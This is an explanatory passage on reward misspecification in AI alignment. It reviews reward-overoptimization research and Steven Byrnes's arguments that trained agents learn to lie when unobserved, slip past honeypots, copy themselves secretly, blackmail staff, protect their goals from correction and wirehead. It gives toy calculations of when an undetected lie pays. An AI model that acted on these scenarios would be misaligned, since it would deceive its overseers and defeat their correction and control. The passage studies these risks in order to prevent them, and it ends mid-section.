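Even a small mistake in the reward may not be tolerable, because Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example in which a slightly wrong reward leads to seriously wrong behaviour. The agent starts in a "common" state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to an "instrumental goal" with a reward of −1, and then to a "terminal goal" with a large reward M. The terminal goal leads straight back to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or the instrumental goal. Leaving the common state is slow, because each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε.

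Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 in the common state and one in each of the other two, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible result. Staying forever at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

Now suppose the designers reward the instrumental goal with 1 point because it leads to what they want. A full round earns (20 + 1)/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward stays there forever and gets the worst possible true result, even though the designers got two of the three rewards exactly right and set the third to only a twentieth of the terminal reward.

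The general theorem concerns a reward function that mixes the true reward r with the value function V of the best strategy:

written reward = (1 − β)r + βV

However small β is, the best strategy under the written reward earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. This happens because the agent can't return to the terminal goal often but can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The theorem covers only this three-state world, and the paper acknowledges that real reward functions are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind.

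Its more practical result concerns rewards learned from human choices. People judge a situation partly by where it leads. For example, someone who hates the taste of vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health. A common method of reward learning treats each choice as evidence of immediate reward alone. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take the future into account, then with unlimited data this method learns V, up to a constant, instead of r. In the warehouse example, the robot would be rewarded for standing in the doorway.

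Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from people. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward was high for getting that far.

### What happens when an agent optimizes a learned reward

A reward learned from human judgements also contains errors from limited data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model optimizes such a reward. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model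 for the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The *KL divergence* measures how far the resulting probabilities of answers have moved from the original ones, and d is its square root. The gain in gold score, R, followed these formulas:

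best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α is how fast optimization helps at first, and β is how strongly it hurts later. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. With made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak would come when picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

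Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions held up in runs with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence only had the same effect as stopping early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. When they replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This goes against the idea that more capable systems always exploit a reward more, though the range of sizes was narrow and none of these models could make plans in the world. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without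 a separate reward model.

These experiments left it unclear how much additional human data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an answer. They treat each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve of true quality and prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is now the number of human comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the designers allow, σ is the spread of quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimization can't add anything to the guaranteed limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The logarithm makes data a weak remedy. Leaving aside p and the constants, doubling the limit means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.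 In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, the predicted form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

In all this work, the worst result of over-optimization is a poor answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when it would cause a catastrophe. They compare two agents. The first acts without information about the world or its designers' wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second knows the world perfectly and maximizes a reward unrelated to what the designers want, so it may rearrange everything. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between what these two agents achieve.

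The proof assumes that the untrained robot does far better, as the designers judge it, than a perfect optimizer of an arbitrary goal. It shows that a fixed reward for outcomes is safe for a capable enough agent only if the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and can still give valuable results. Much of the conclusion is already contained in the assumption about arbitrary goals, which some people doubt. The proof also does not cover rewards that judge actions directly or rewards that people keep adjusting, as Silver and Sutton propose.

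### Why Byrnes rejects a classifier as the reward

Human feedback has nonetheless helped make language models polite and useful. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an imaginary critic asks why the same method wouldn't work for brain-like AGI. Designers could collect many examples of good and bad behaviour, train a classifier on them, and use its output as the reward.

Byrnes answers that the reward plays a much smaller role in a language model, where it only adjusts behaviour learned in pretraining. If developers let the model optimize the classifier too strongly, it finds odd outputs that score highly, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. This makes the model useless but harmless, so developers benefit from limiting the optimization.

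A brain-like AGI would have no such behaviour to start from, and its reward would have to shape everything it does. If its designers allowed only small changes from its random starting point, it would do little more than writhe around, so they would have to let it optimize strongly. Byrnes expects it to find the classifier's errors as well, but to exploit them with the foresight of people who plan a moon landing or a palace coup and succeed on the first attempt.

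The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. In Byrnes's invented figures, a language model's chance of writing a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights to 30 percent after training. That change requires a KL divergence of at least 0.3 × ln(0.3/10⁻⁵⁰) + 0.7 × ln 0.7, or about 34. If human comparisons alone had to support it, with K equal to log M, designers would need about e³⁴ of them, or hundreds of trillions. This is a loose comparison, because nobody has tested the formula on a learner with random weights, and a brain-like AGI would learn its world model without any reward. Still, it shows why a classifier's success at light corrections is weak evidence that the same classifier would work for building an agent's whole behaviour.

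Designers could add a penalty for anything unlike the classifier's training examples. Byrnes thinks this would also stop the AGI from having original ideas, which are the reason for building it. He expects a good reward function to look more like readable code than a trained classifier.

### Lying and getting caught

Byrnes sees a more basic problem, which even a classifier that agreed perfectly with its human judges would have. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that every behaviorist reward function, meaning one that depends only on what can be observed from outside, will eventually produce an AI that schemes. This includes both rewards for outcomes, such as a high score in a game, and classifiers that rate behaviour. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying. Byrnes argues that training favours avoiding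 detection over honesty, because an agent that breaks rules only when it can get away with it earns more reward than one that always follows them.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a lie gains the agent 1 point, getting caught loses it 10, and overseers catch 30 percent of lies. A caught lie then scores 1 − 10 = −9 points, an uncaught lie scores +1, and an honest answer scores 0.

| What the agent does | Average reward per opportunity |
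|---|---|
| Never lies | 0 |
| Always lies | 0.3 × (−9) + 0.7 × 1 = −2 |
| Lies only when nobody will catch it | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

A penalty for lying teaches an agent that lying is bad only if the agent can't tell when it is being observed. Otherwise, it learns to lie when unobserved. It doesn't need to be certain that no one is watching. Suppose a lie earns 1 point and getting caught loses 10. If the agent estimates its chance of getting caught at q, the expected reward for lying is 1 − 10q, which is positive whenever q is below 10 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that limit to 1 percent but doesn't remove it. A planner with a good world model may not have to try an unobserved lie to learn this, because it can predict that no penalty will follow.

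Some people expect the agent to learn the simpler rule, "don't lie", without an exception for undetected lies. Byrnes replies that existing programs already learn exceptions that affect their reward. For example, a program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue. He thinks a preference for simplicity would determine which rule the agent learns only if the agent had no evidence either way, and an agent that has gained from undetected lies has evidence for the exception.

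The toy case assumes that lying increases reward, and it covers only small lies. Byrnes goes much further and expects the AI to want to copy itself secretly onto the internet, where the copy would gather money and power by any means. The copy would help with almost any goal. If the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, its copy could run extra experiments and hire ghostwriters. If it wanted reward for its own sake, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting the reward as high as possible. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because learning algorithms often fail to find the strategy that would bring the most reward.

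To explain how small lies could lead to this ambition, Byrnes compares the AI to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and then says he would like to go to outer space. Parents can easily keep him out of a rocket, but to keep him from wanting to go, they would have to make sure he never enjoyed being high up, even on a hill or in a tree. Byrnes argues that overseers likewise can't prevent an AI from ever benefiting from a trivial breach of the rules. The comparison makes the step plausible, but it isn't evidence that an AI would take it, since many children who like climbing trees don't want to go to space.

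### Why traps do not remove the wish

Developers can set *honeypots*, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the AI whenever it takes one. Byrnes favours using them as a check. He accepts that an AI which can't tell honeypots from real opportunities might behave well out of caution, though he expects very powerful AIs to learn the difference. But he denies that punishment would remove the wish to misbehave.

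Byrnes gives the example of a man in prison who tries to escape several times and gets a harsh punishment each time. One day the guards are dead after a riot, the front door is open, and a bus outside is about to leave for a country that won't send him back. Nobody would expect him to stay in his cell and wait for the police, because his punishments only taught him which escapes fail. Byrnes similarly expects an AI to have one concept for breaking rules successfully, which it likes, and another for getting caught, which it dislikes. Falling into a trap would only move that particular action from the first concept to the second.

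The example is less conclusive than it looks, because the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, and his wish has sources that the prison doesn't control. An AI's wishes would come from the same training as its punishments. Byrnes's argument requires the AI to have either a taste for undetected rule-breaking, learned from earlier successes, or some other goal that escaping would serve. If overseers caught nearly everything from the beginning of training, the taste for rule-breaking might never form, but the other kind of goal would remain, since a copy of the AI on the outside would be useful for almost any long-term goal.

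### Why fixing each failure stops working

The obvious objection to the bicycle, boat and ladder examples is that somebody noticed the problem and could change the reward. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", in which programmers train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward or the training when it misbehaves, and train it again. He agrees that the loop has been adequate for all reinforcement-learning research so far, and that companies have every reason to use it. When people tell him that developers are already reducing reward hacking in language models, he replies that the lies OpenAI's o3 model told were obvious, and that developers know how to train away obvious faults.

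Fixing a reward function by trial and error depends on the programmers seeing each failure before it does lasting damage. The boat-racing agent drove in circles in full view because it had no model of the programmers watching it. An agent that understands its situation can predict that the programmers will change its reward or retrain it if they see what it is doing. If its goals favour continuing, it has a reason to hide the behaviour. Repairs then remove only the failures that the programmers can see, and an agent with a hidden failure looks the same to them as one they have fixed.

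The reward function's corrections may also come too late. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that the reward function corrects an agent's critic only after the agent carries out a plan. If the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function, the agent may already be out of reach of the correction. He expects companies to make a great deal of money from scheming agents until one of them acts.

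Marklund and colleagues describe a milder version that involves no deception. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands repeatedly. Treatment starts by asking a patient to resist the urge for perhaps a minute, then gradually increases the time. A reward function learned from transcripts of good therapists would probably reward those early short exercises. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI might repeat the short exercises forever. A responsible company would notice and fix this, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step that needs its own fix.

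How much this matters depends on whether agents become good at concealment before programmers become good at detecting it. The older examples don't show which will happen first, because none of those agents could conceal anything.

### Objections from readers

In his post on behaviorist rewards, Byrnes wrote that AI assistants might help people catch misbehaviour, but that his argument would still hold because they would never be perfect. One commenter replied that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent in training can't systematically exploit them, which is a high standard but lower than perfection. The commenter also complained that Byrnes treats a hostile AI as perfectly capable but assumes every helpful AI is full of flaws.

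In the toy case, this commenter's standard means that the agent can never identify a lie whose chance of detection is below 10 percent. Some lies would still go undetected by luck, but the agent could not learn to choose them, and lying would lose it points on average. Byrnes answers that he is arguing only about what the AI would do if it were sure of getting away with it. This answer preserves his claim about what the AI wants but makes the claim less alarming. An AI that wants to escape but never finds a safe opportunity would still count as a schemer by his definition, and he says this outcome would be great news.

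Byrnes had also argued that the AI assistants would scheme too, since they would come from the same sort of training. The commenter proposed starting with a person who isn't scheming. That person would help oversee a slightly stronger AI, which would then help oversee the next one. Byrnes conceded that this was a valid answer to what he had written and changed the post, although he doubts the plan for other reasons. He also gave less emphasis to a passage about a gradual progression from flattery to manipulation to mind control, after accepting that capable assistants might keep an AI of similar ability from going too far in that direction.

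Another objection was that developers reward an AI for what it did over a limited period, usually a short one for present systems. A secret bid for power should therefore appeal to the AI only if it increases its reward within that period. Byrnes answers that people's plans don't have this limit, and mentions his ten-year-old son, who has a 30-year career plan. The reply is fair for an agent that plans as people do, but it assumes that brain-like AGI would plan this way no matter what its designers did to keep its goals short-term.

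A commenter with a background in statistics thought over-optimization of learned rewards was a solved problem. The commenter proposed that the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract a large margin, perhaps five standard deviations, from the reward for anything unfamiliar. The agent would then avoid strange plans until it had found a safe way to learn more about them. The penalty would shrink as the agent learned, which would also answer Byrnes's complaint that penalizing unfamiliar behaviour blocks new ideas. Aouad and colleagues note that researchers have found that cautious rewards of this kind can reduce over-optimization in language models.

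The proposal works well against the repeated "bean", because the classifier has been trained on nothing similar and should be uncertain about it. It works less well against a convincing lie. If human judges believed many such lies and marked the answers as good, the classifier has learned from those answers and is unlikely to be uncertain about the next one.

One reader pointed out that the argument seems to apply equally to non-behaviorist rewards, which depend partly on what the AI is thinking. An AI that understood itself well enough might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it might learn to hide a lie from an outside observer. Byrnes partly agreed, saying that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some such rewards, such as one for curiosity, and that he still had to work out whether it fails for others.

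## The case that learned goals depart from the reward

Even a reward function that scored every outcome correctly would not determine what a brain-like AGI wants, because the AGI chooses plans by its critic's estimates. The critic learned from past experience and can be wrong about anything new. *The technical alignment problem* gives the example of an AGI thinking for the first time of killing its operator or hacking into its own reward signal. The critic matches pieces of the new thought to older thoughts that did lead to reward or punishment, which Byrnes considers fragile. The critic has the least experience with new ideas, which are what make an AGI useful.

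### How the same rewards can teach different goals

In the warehouse example, every charger in the training building stood under a yellow sign. Suppose the critic rates a place by adding one number for a charger and another for a yellow sign. Reaching a charger earns 10 points, so any two numbers that add up to 10 predict the reward perfectly. The robot could value only chargers (10 and 0), only signs (0 and 10), or some of each.

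The pair of numbers the critic learns depends on the learning rule. If both numbers start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, the first visit gives an error of 10 and raises each number by 5. The critic now predicts 5 + 5 = 10, so the error is zero and more training in that building changes nothing. If the robot moves to a building where signs and chargers are in different places, it will still value them equally.

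Byrnes gives a more extreme example, a critic that assigns high value to the reward signal itself. Such a critic also fits whatever rewards an AGI has received. An AGI with this critic might try *wireheading*, or taking control of its own reward signal, though researchers dispute whether agents would learn such a goal.

The critic can also credit the wrong cause. If Tessa punches someone in the stomach and the victim mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim will feel nervous around Jessa. Byrnes considers human superstitions a good example of the same error. Early in training, an AGI can hardly avoid such errors, because the critic can assign value only to concepts in the world model, which starts without any.

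In 2022, two groups showed that trained agents can pursue goals that differ from what they were rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, in levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following another player that knew the order. When they replaced that player with one that took the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and lost points.

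The reward function was correct in both experiments, but during training it gave the same reward for two different goals. The researchers tested the agents after training had ended, so the agents couldn't learn from their mistakes. The results therefore show that agents can learn wrong goals from correct rewards, but not how long a wrong goal would survive in an agent that kept learning.

### Why a continual learner often corrects itself

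Byrnes thinks a misgeneralized goal often wouldn't survive for long. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he complains that people who work on language models overrate goal misgeneralization because they imagine a system that developers train and then deploy. Brain-like AGI would keep learning while it worked, so once it acted on a mistaken value, the reward would start to correct its critic.

For example, suppose the warehouse robot has a learning rate of 0.5 and visits a sign without a charger (no reward) and a charger without a sign (10 points) the same number of times.

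| Visits to each | Value of a sign alone | Value of a charger alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

After one visit to each, the robot already prefers chargers.

Byrnes makes the same point about people in an exchange with a commenter. Nobody 100,000 years ago ate ice cream, played video games or took fentanyl, but people have since found all three, and all three strongly trigger the brain's innate rewards. He concludes that a powerful learner tends to discover what its reward function rewards, even when this is nothing like what it first learned to pursue. Similarly, a chess program that first learns that losing its queen is bad can later learn when to sacrifice it.

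Byrnes makes two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as permanently editing its own reward function or building another AGI. If one of the yellow signs hung over the back of a lorry that was about to leave, the robot's critic would learn that the sign was worthless only after the lorry had driven off with the robot. The second is what he calls *deliberate incomplete exploration*. An agent that understands itself may avoid an experience because it foresees that the experience would change what it wants.

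### How an agent protects its values from its reward

To illustrate deliberate incomplete exploration, Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025) that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted.

The same happens with stronger drugs. Although the brain's innate reward for taking a highly addictive drug would be large, someone who knows what addiction does can predict that they would lose their job and friends. Their critic already assigns high value to both, so they rate the plan as bad. They never take the drug, so they never receive the reward that could change their mind. Some people who are already addicted go further. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. Byrnes describes this as people editing their reward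 function to agree with their value function.

It is sensible for a person to avoid heroin because they foresee addiction. The same foresight in an AGI can be a problem for its programmers, who rely on the reward function they wrote to shape what the AGI wants. If the AGI has learned a desire they dislike and can predict that a certain experience in training would remove it, this foresight would lead the AGI to avoid that experience. Such foresight can also work in the programmers' favour, since an AGI that already wants the right things could keep a flawed reward from changing its desires.

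An AGI would also have more direct ways than a person to control how its desires change, because editing code is much easier than brain surgery. It could lower its own learning rate or build a successor that learns differently. It could even give itself a way to pause each change to its desires, inspect it, and undo it.

Byrnes expects most AGIs to want this kind of control. For example, a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is halfway through a years-long disarmament project would refuse a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. If he attended, he would stop working on the project. Almost any goal about the distant future gives an agent a similar reason to keep that goal. This is an instance of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and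 gaining resources.

He says this is a very strong default but not inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want and think they have grown wiser, though he admits this may be a rationalization. A commenter objected that ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and that a mind far more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann's might do so. The human examples show that an intelligent agent can accept changes to its goals, but they are weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do, particularly one without human drives.

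An AGI's values start out random, so training has to change them. At first the AGI is too incompetent to interfere with this training. By the time it can, the designers need it to be *corrigible*, meaning that it wants people to stay informed and able to correct it or switch it off. *The technical alignment problem* calls the shift from relying on incompetence to relying on corrigibility a "terrifying handoff". Byrnes does not think designers can realistically prevent a highly intelligent AGI from interfering if it wants to.

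An AGI might work against a desire it already has. Byrnes imagines one that wants to obey the law but dislikes wanting to. It might hack into itself to remove the desire, or steer its own thoughts so that the critic learns the wrong lesson. He considers this unlikely to arise by itself, because wanting to obey the law leads to obeying it, which the AGI already wants. But people often have desires they would rather not have, and he thinks pride or shame about how others see them is almost always involved.

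### Whether a wrong goal could last anyway

In an exchange about Silver and Sutton's proposal, one commenter argued that Byrnes worries too much about specification gaming and too little about goal misgeneralization. The commenter expects the critic to learn a complicated stand-in for the reward, which would lead to alien behaviour in very unfamiliar situations.

Byrnes answered, as above, that continual learning corrects such errors. The commenter replied that these goals might never conflict with any reward the agent receives. A person might conclude that all sentient minds matter, whatever they are made of, or that only happy flesh-and-blood humans do. Both conclusions bring the same reward in everyday life, so reward never corrects either. The commenter added that an AI would prevent further changes to its values once they were coherent enough, and that people would eventually be unable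 to judge its work.

Byrnes agreed that self-modification is an important kind of irreversible action, and that nobody can write a reward function for judging behaviour that stays reliable all the way to superintelligence. But he disagreed about the example. He thinks a person who believes a computer program is suffering can feel distress at the thought, so human reward does respond to the difference.

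Byrnes has the better argument about ordinary conduct. A goal that regularly reduces the agent's reward will weaken, as the value of the yellow sign does in the table. But this takes several visits, and an agent that acts in the world may do harm each time. It also requires a reward that differs between the right goal and the wrong one. A behaviorist reward function often won't provide this, since it can't respond to why the agent did something. The exceptions also matter a great deal, because an AGI that copied itself or built a successor might never come under its designers' control again.

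The commenter has less support for the claim that the learned goal would be alien. The agents in the 2022 experiments learned goals that are easy to understand, such as running to the end of the level. A more capable system than these small ones might learn something stranger, but neither the commenter nor Byrnes offers an experiment showing this.

### How new ideas change the agent

An AGI that kept learning would also change in ways that no reward caused. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes compares learning to evolution, which produces variations, selects those that work better, and builds new variations on those. In science, people likewise propose ideas and keep the ones that seem true or useful, and the next generation builds on them. This is how people today came to know so much more than the ancient Egyptians did. Byrnes writes that AGI is less about knowing how to do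 many things than about being able to figure out how to do new ones.

He argued that the language models of early 2025 did not do this to any significant degree. A person who realizes that a belief makes no sense can permanently drop it, and new textbooks leave out ideas that turned out to be wrong. Those models could build on their conclusions only within the text they were processing, or when their developers retrained them. His claim needs rechecking as developers find ways to let models keep what they learn.

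Brain-like AGI would accumulate changes to its weights as it worked. It would think of actions it had never considered and come to see its surroundings differently, so its values would have to apply to situations unlike those in training, even if nothing outside the AGI had changed. Byrnes therefore warns that an AGI with good intentions at one moment "becomes a different AGI as you run it". Any weaker AI supervising it would face the same difficulty, because the supervisor would have to learn the same new ideas.

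A change in an agent's beliefs can affect what its goal means. Someone whose aim in life is to get into heaven has a problem if they stop believing in heaven. Byrnes calls this an *ontological crisis*, in which part of an agent's picture of the world has to be rebuilt on a new foundation. Suppose an AGI's goal is to do what its user wants. This seems clear while the AGI thinks of the user as a single rational agent. If it later learns that the user has a brain made of neurons and contradictory wishes that depend on the situation, it may still have the same goal, but it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to.

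Such a crisis may come without warning. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AGI has been consistently helpful for seven years, and people have gradually given it more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and no longer values human lives above rocks. Seven years of good behaviour would not show how the AGI would respond to an idea it had not yet had. The example is deliberately silly, and a system that helpful might ask someone before acting on its new opinion.

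### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known version of this worry in 2022, calling it the *sharp left turn*. He argued that an AI's abilities may at some point extend rapidly to many new areas, while whatever made it behave well does not. Byrnes's account offers a reason to expect this. Once AIs could generate, select and accumulate ideas without human help, they could move far beyond existing knowledge, and their values would have to apply in situations where no training had tested them.

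The main historical comparison is with humans, whose abilities grew far faster than evolution could change their genes. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replies that this happened for reasons specific to evolution. Animals take billions of learning steps during their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and evolution adjusts their genes only slightly. Culture let humans pass on what they had learned, which put to use a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes the same argument and concludes that AI research has no similar, perhaps billionfold, reserve of unused learning that a new method could suddenly release.

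Pope's reply weakens the case for a sudden jump in AI abilities. It does less to answer Byrnes's worry about values, since an AI could also reach unfamiliar ideas gradually. A gradual change would still give people more time to notice and correct problems.

A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* thought the evidence so far should make people more optimistic about keeping AIs aligned as they grow more capable. Byrnes took this to mean that no sharp left turn has happened yet, so none will, though he admitted this paraphrase was uncharitable. He answered that the available models lacked the process he expects to cause one. If he is right, their good behaviour is little evidence about a sharp left turn, and his prediction had not yet been properly tested. He is mostly pessimistic in the post, but suggests some approaches that might work.

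### Correcting the values too little or too much

Designers can keep correcting values that drift or misgeneralize, but *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explains that the longer reward updates the critic, the more closely the AGI's desires match the reward function, including any flaws in it. Designers could instead stop or limit these updates and still let the world model learn.

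Suppose an AI assistant gets its reward from users' praise, and its critic has a learning rate of 0.5. Honest help earns 10 points, and the critic values it at 10. Bullying users into praising the assistant would earn 12, but the critic values it at −2 because it resembles rude behaviour that lost points in the past. If the assistant happens to try bullying, the first success gives a prediction error of 12 − (−2) = 14 and raises the value to 5. The second raises it to 8.5 and the third to 10.25, after which the assistant prefers bullying to honest help.

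The assistant would have gone on helping honestly if its designers had stopped the updates after the second success. Byrnes calls the danger of updating for too long *over-sculpting*, which leads to specification gaming. Stopping too early is also dangerous, since the warehouse robot would have gone on valuing yellow signs if its updates had stopped at the end of its training. Byrnes calls this *under-sculpting*, which leads to goal misgeneralization. A commenter pointed out that the terms suggest a safe middle, whereas an AGI could have both problems at once.

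A critic that predicted reward perfectly would assign enormous value to wireheading, which means taking control of the reward signal. Any critic that valued it less would, by definition, be misaligned with the reward function. Byrnes concludes that designers sometimes have to prevent an update that would make the critic more accurate.

Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time, the simplest way to do this, is too crude. In ordinary statistics, stopping early works when a learner picks up the true pattern first and the errors later. But an AGI may learn the wrong goal first. Byrnes is fairly sure that it would learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching it.

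He therefore looks at ways to stop some updates and allow others. Human compassion may work like this. In his theory, people learn to recognise someone's feelings when that person is in front of them, and this learning pauses when nobody is there. They can then still feel for an absent friend without gradually learning that hurting the friend has no consequences.

Another method is to find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the AGI's world model, make it extremely valuable to the critic, and prevent any other desire from becoming as strong. Byrnes proposed a version of this in 2023, and the researcher John Wentworth proposed something similar in 2022. The AGI could still become very capable, because it would keep learning about the world and could plan without acquiring new desires. Limiting new desires might slow its learning of habits, but Byrnes thinks designers could allow them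 as long as they stayed weak.

He has become more pessimistic about this plan. A minor problem is that the result of stopping updates is hard to predict, because it depends on which desires the AGI happened to learn first. The major problem is what he calls *concept extrapolation*. "Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that fit together well in familiar situations but can conflict in new ones. For example, it's unclear whether persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith would help them flourish. Future technology could create much stranger cases.

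A person faced with such a case keeps thinking about it and notices how each possibility feels, which brings in their social instincts. Byrnes argues that this makes "human flourishing" seem a more reliable guide than it is, because people partly use the term to mean "whatever seems good to me on reflection". An AGI without those instincts would have only the associations. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones it had no feelings about.

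One commenter doubted this, arguing that the language model Claude Opus already reasons carefully about unfamiliar moral questions with intuitions it got from training. The commenter also thought much of morality comes from culture and deliberate reasoning, since for most of history people with normal social instincts saw slaves suffer every day and did not object. Byrnes replied that Claude's intuitions come mainly from imitating human text, which brain-like AGI would not do, and that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to. But he also said he might be missing something about how well people handle truly unfamiliar moral questions.

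Researchers disagree about how bad the result of a misapplied concept would be. Some expect the AGI to scheme and wipe out humanity, while others expect it to go wrong gradually or to produce a future that is good but much worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first view, partly because he thinks many common moral ideas rest on confusions that a better understanding of the world would clear up. He admits he has no crisp argument for this.

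One remaining hope is to give the AGI a goal so precise that no discovery could make it ambiguous. Byrnes does not think this is obviously doomed. But the goal would have to stay precise in any future the AGI might bring about, be safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect society from other AIs that are out of control. He doesn't know of any goal that meets all three conditions.

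## The view that feedback, constraints or short horizons can fix the reward

Designers might not need a correct reward function from the start if they can repair a flawed one in time, rule out the worst plans, or keep the agent from planning far ahead. David Silver and Richard Sutton rely on users' feedback to repair the reward. Yann LeCun would use fixed objectives to restrict a planner, and a group at Google DeepMind would train agents to look only one step ahead.

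### A reward that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human judges limit what an AI can learn. People usually rate a language model's answers before anyone has acted on them. If the raters can't see why a strategy is good, they mark it down, so the AI never gets much beyond what they understand. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened afterwards. For example, someone who ate a cake says whether it was tasty, instead of an expert assessing the recipe. Other grounded signals include profits, exam results and carbon dioxide levels.

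An assistant that maximized only one of these signals would be no use to someone with a different goal, so the plan has two levels. At the lower level, a neural network observes the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward. If the user types "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. At the upper level, users report how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the signals. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

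Suppose the fitness reward starts as thousands of steps per day plus hours of sleep. (The numbers are invented, and heart rate is left out.) Long walks and short nights, with 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep, earn 12 + 6 = 18. Moderate walks and full nights, with 8,000 steps and 8 hours, earn 8 + 8 = 16, so the assistant recommends the long walks. When the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level triples the weight on sleep. Long walks now earn 12 + 18 = 30 and moderate walks earn 8 + 24 = 32, so the assistant recommends moderate walks instead, without anyone having needed to know the right weights in advance.

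Silver and Sutton think this makes such agents safer in some ways. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing concern or distress and change its behaviour. If it had been told to make paperclips, people's concern could lead to a change in the reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They also expect the physical world to slow progress, since even an AI-designed drug needs trials that can't finish overnight.

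Silver made the same argument on a DeepMind podcast. He said that if a system's overall goal were to support human well-being and it understood signs of distress, it would adjust its mix of goals once its paperclips began to upset people. He also said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. The chapter likewise says there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and warns that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

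### How feedback can fail

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks this plan would produce an AI that doesn't care whether its users live or die. In the fitness example, the AI could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise forever on pain of death, or drug them to increase their hours of sleep. An AI with five years to teach someone Spanish could copy itself, earn or steal money around the world, and spend it on tutors or bribing the examiner.

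Adding the paint shaker to the example shows why different weights don't help.

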